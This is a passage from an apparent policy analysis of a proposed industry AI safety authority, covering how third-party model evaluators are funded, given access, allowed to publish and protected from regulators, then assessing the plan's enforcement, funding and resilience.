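Most of the schemes described so far rely on third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or audit its safety practices. Under the accord, each developer picks its own evaluators. Cato sees this as an advantage because auditors won't need a government licence. However, licences didn't keep the auditors in Gujarat honest. The authority's plan to certify auditors would therefore achieve little unless the authority also decided who audits whom and who pays for the audits.

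Some evaluators avoid developers' money. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used their free model access and computing credits. It relies on donors, who can lose interest or have their own opinions. Government funding has problems too, as CAISSI's budget and silence show. An evaluator with several kinds of income is safer than one with a single reliable patron. A common fund run by the authority could be one source, if no member could cut its share after a bad report.

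An evaluator can't find much without access, no matter who pays it. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what evaluators see and can end the arrangement when they like. The problem is growing because more models work as agents that take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of one that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is right may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so the tester needs the full record of what the agent did.

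Developers may be reluctant to hand over such records because they contain trade secrets or customers' data. A standard contract could settle what testers can access before anyone finds a problem. It might guarantee them the final version of the model, the complete logs of their own tests and answers to their questions within five working days. A developer that refused could no longer describe its decision as a detail of one negotiation, because these would be the industry's normal terms.

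Amodei has called for evaluators to work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could see how staff respond when a test goes badly, which INPO's inspectors found more revealing than any document. But an evaluator who spends a year with the same engineers may start to accept their excuses, so the authority should rotate evaluators between companies. Rotation would raise the same secrecy problem as assigning testers by lot.

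Evaluators may also lack the freedom to publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Developers can reasonably check a report for secrets and for instructions that would help attackers. But if they must approve everything, readers can't know what the evaluator left out to get permission. The authority could let a developer request specific deletions within, say, 14 days, and have someone independent decide any dispute. The evaluator would be free to say that something had been deleted.

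The government may also force evaluators to hand over what they know. AI Central reports that the FTC planned to demand documents and testimony from METR, which had examined several of the incidents under investigation. The agency may have good reasons, but developers will be more careful about what they show an evaluator if a regulator can obtain it later. INPO faced the same problem and won limited protection in court. Australia's announcement leaves open whether the government could use companies' incident reports against them. Until a law settles such questions, evaluators can't honestly promise confidentiality.

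### The plan on the five tests

The authority can't yet have changed its members' practices, but its founders could make it possible to test later whether it has. They would need to start collecting data on the practices of both members and companies that stay out before the first rule takes effect. Without that baseline, the authority may never be able to prove that it achieved anything.

The plan looks promising on repeated procedures because a small staff could handle incident reports and approve auditors every week, and both jobs would affect what companies do. The authority hasn't published any procedures yet.

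The planned body would fail the test of authority as it stands, since no report describes a way for it to make a powerful member comply. The three founders could change this without waiting for Congress. Each could sign a contract that lets the body delay a release by up to 30 days, and deposit a large sum with a third party, which the company would lose if it launched anyway. A deposit of $500 million would deter many of the breaches that expulsion wouldn't. The companies' willingness to sign such a contract would be better evidence of their intentions than the choice of a chief executive. However, a contract among competitors to delay products would need careful antitrust advice.

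The authority would probably have fewer funders than the Frontier Model Forum. If three founders paid equal shares, losing one would cost the authority a third of its income, compared with a sixth for the forum. Members could protect the authority by paying several years' fees in advance. Its access to information and its role in testing are both undecided. If each company may choose what to disclose, the authority will have no more information than the forum does.

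The body doesn't exist yet, so no shock has tested it. The plan for it has already survived the collapse of the White House's draft order and Hassabis's departure from his job, though these setbacks removed federal oversight from the plan. The companies haven't yet had to give up anything for it, and they would still lose little by abandoning it.
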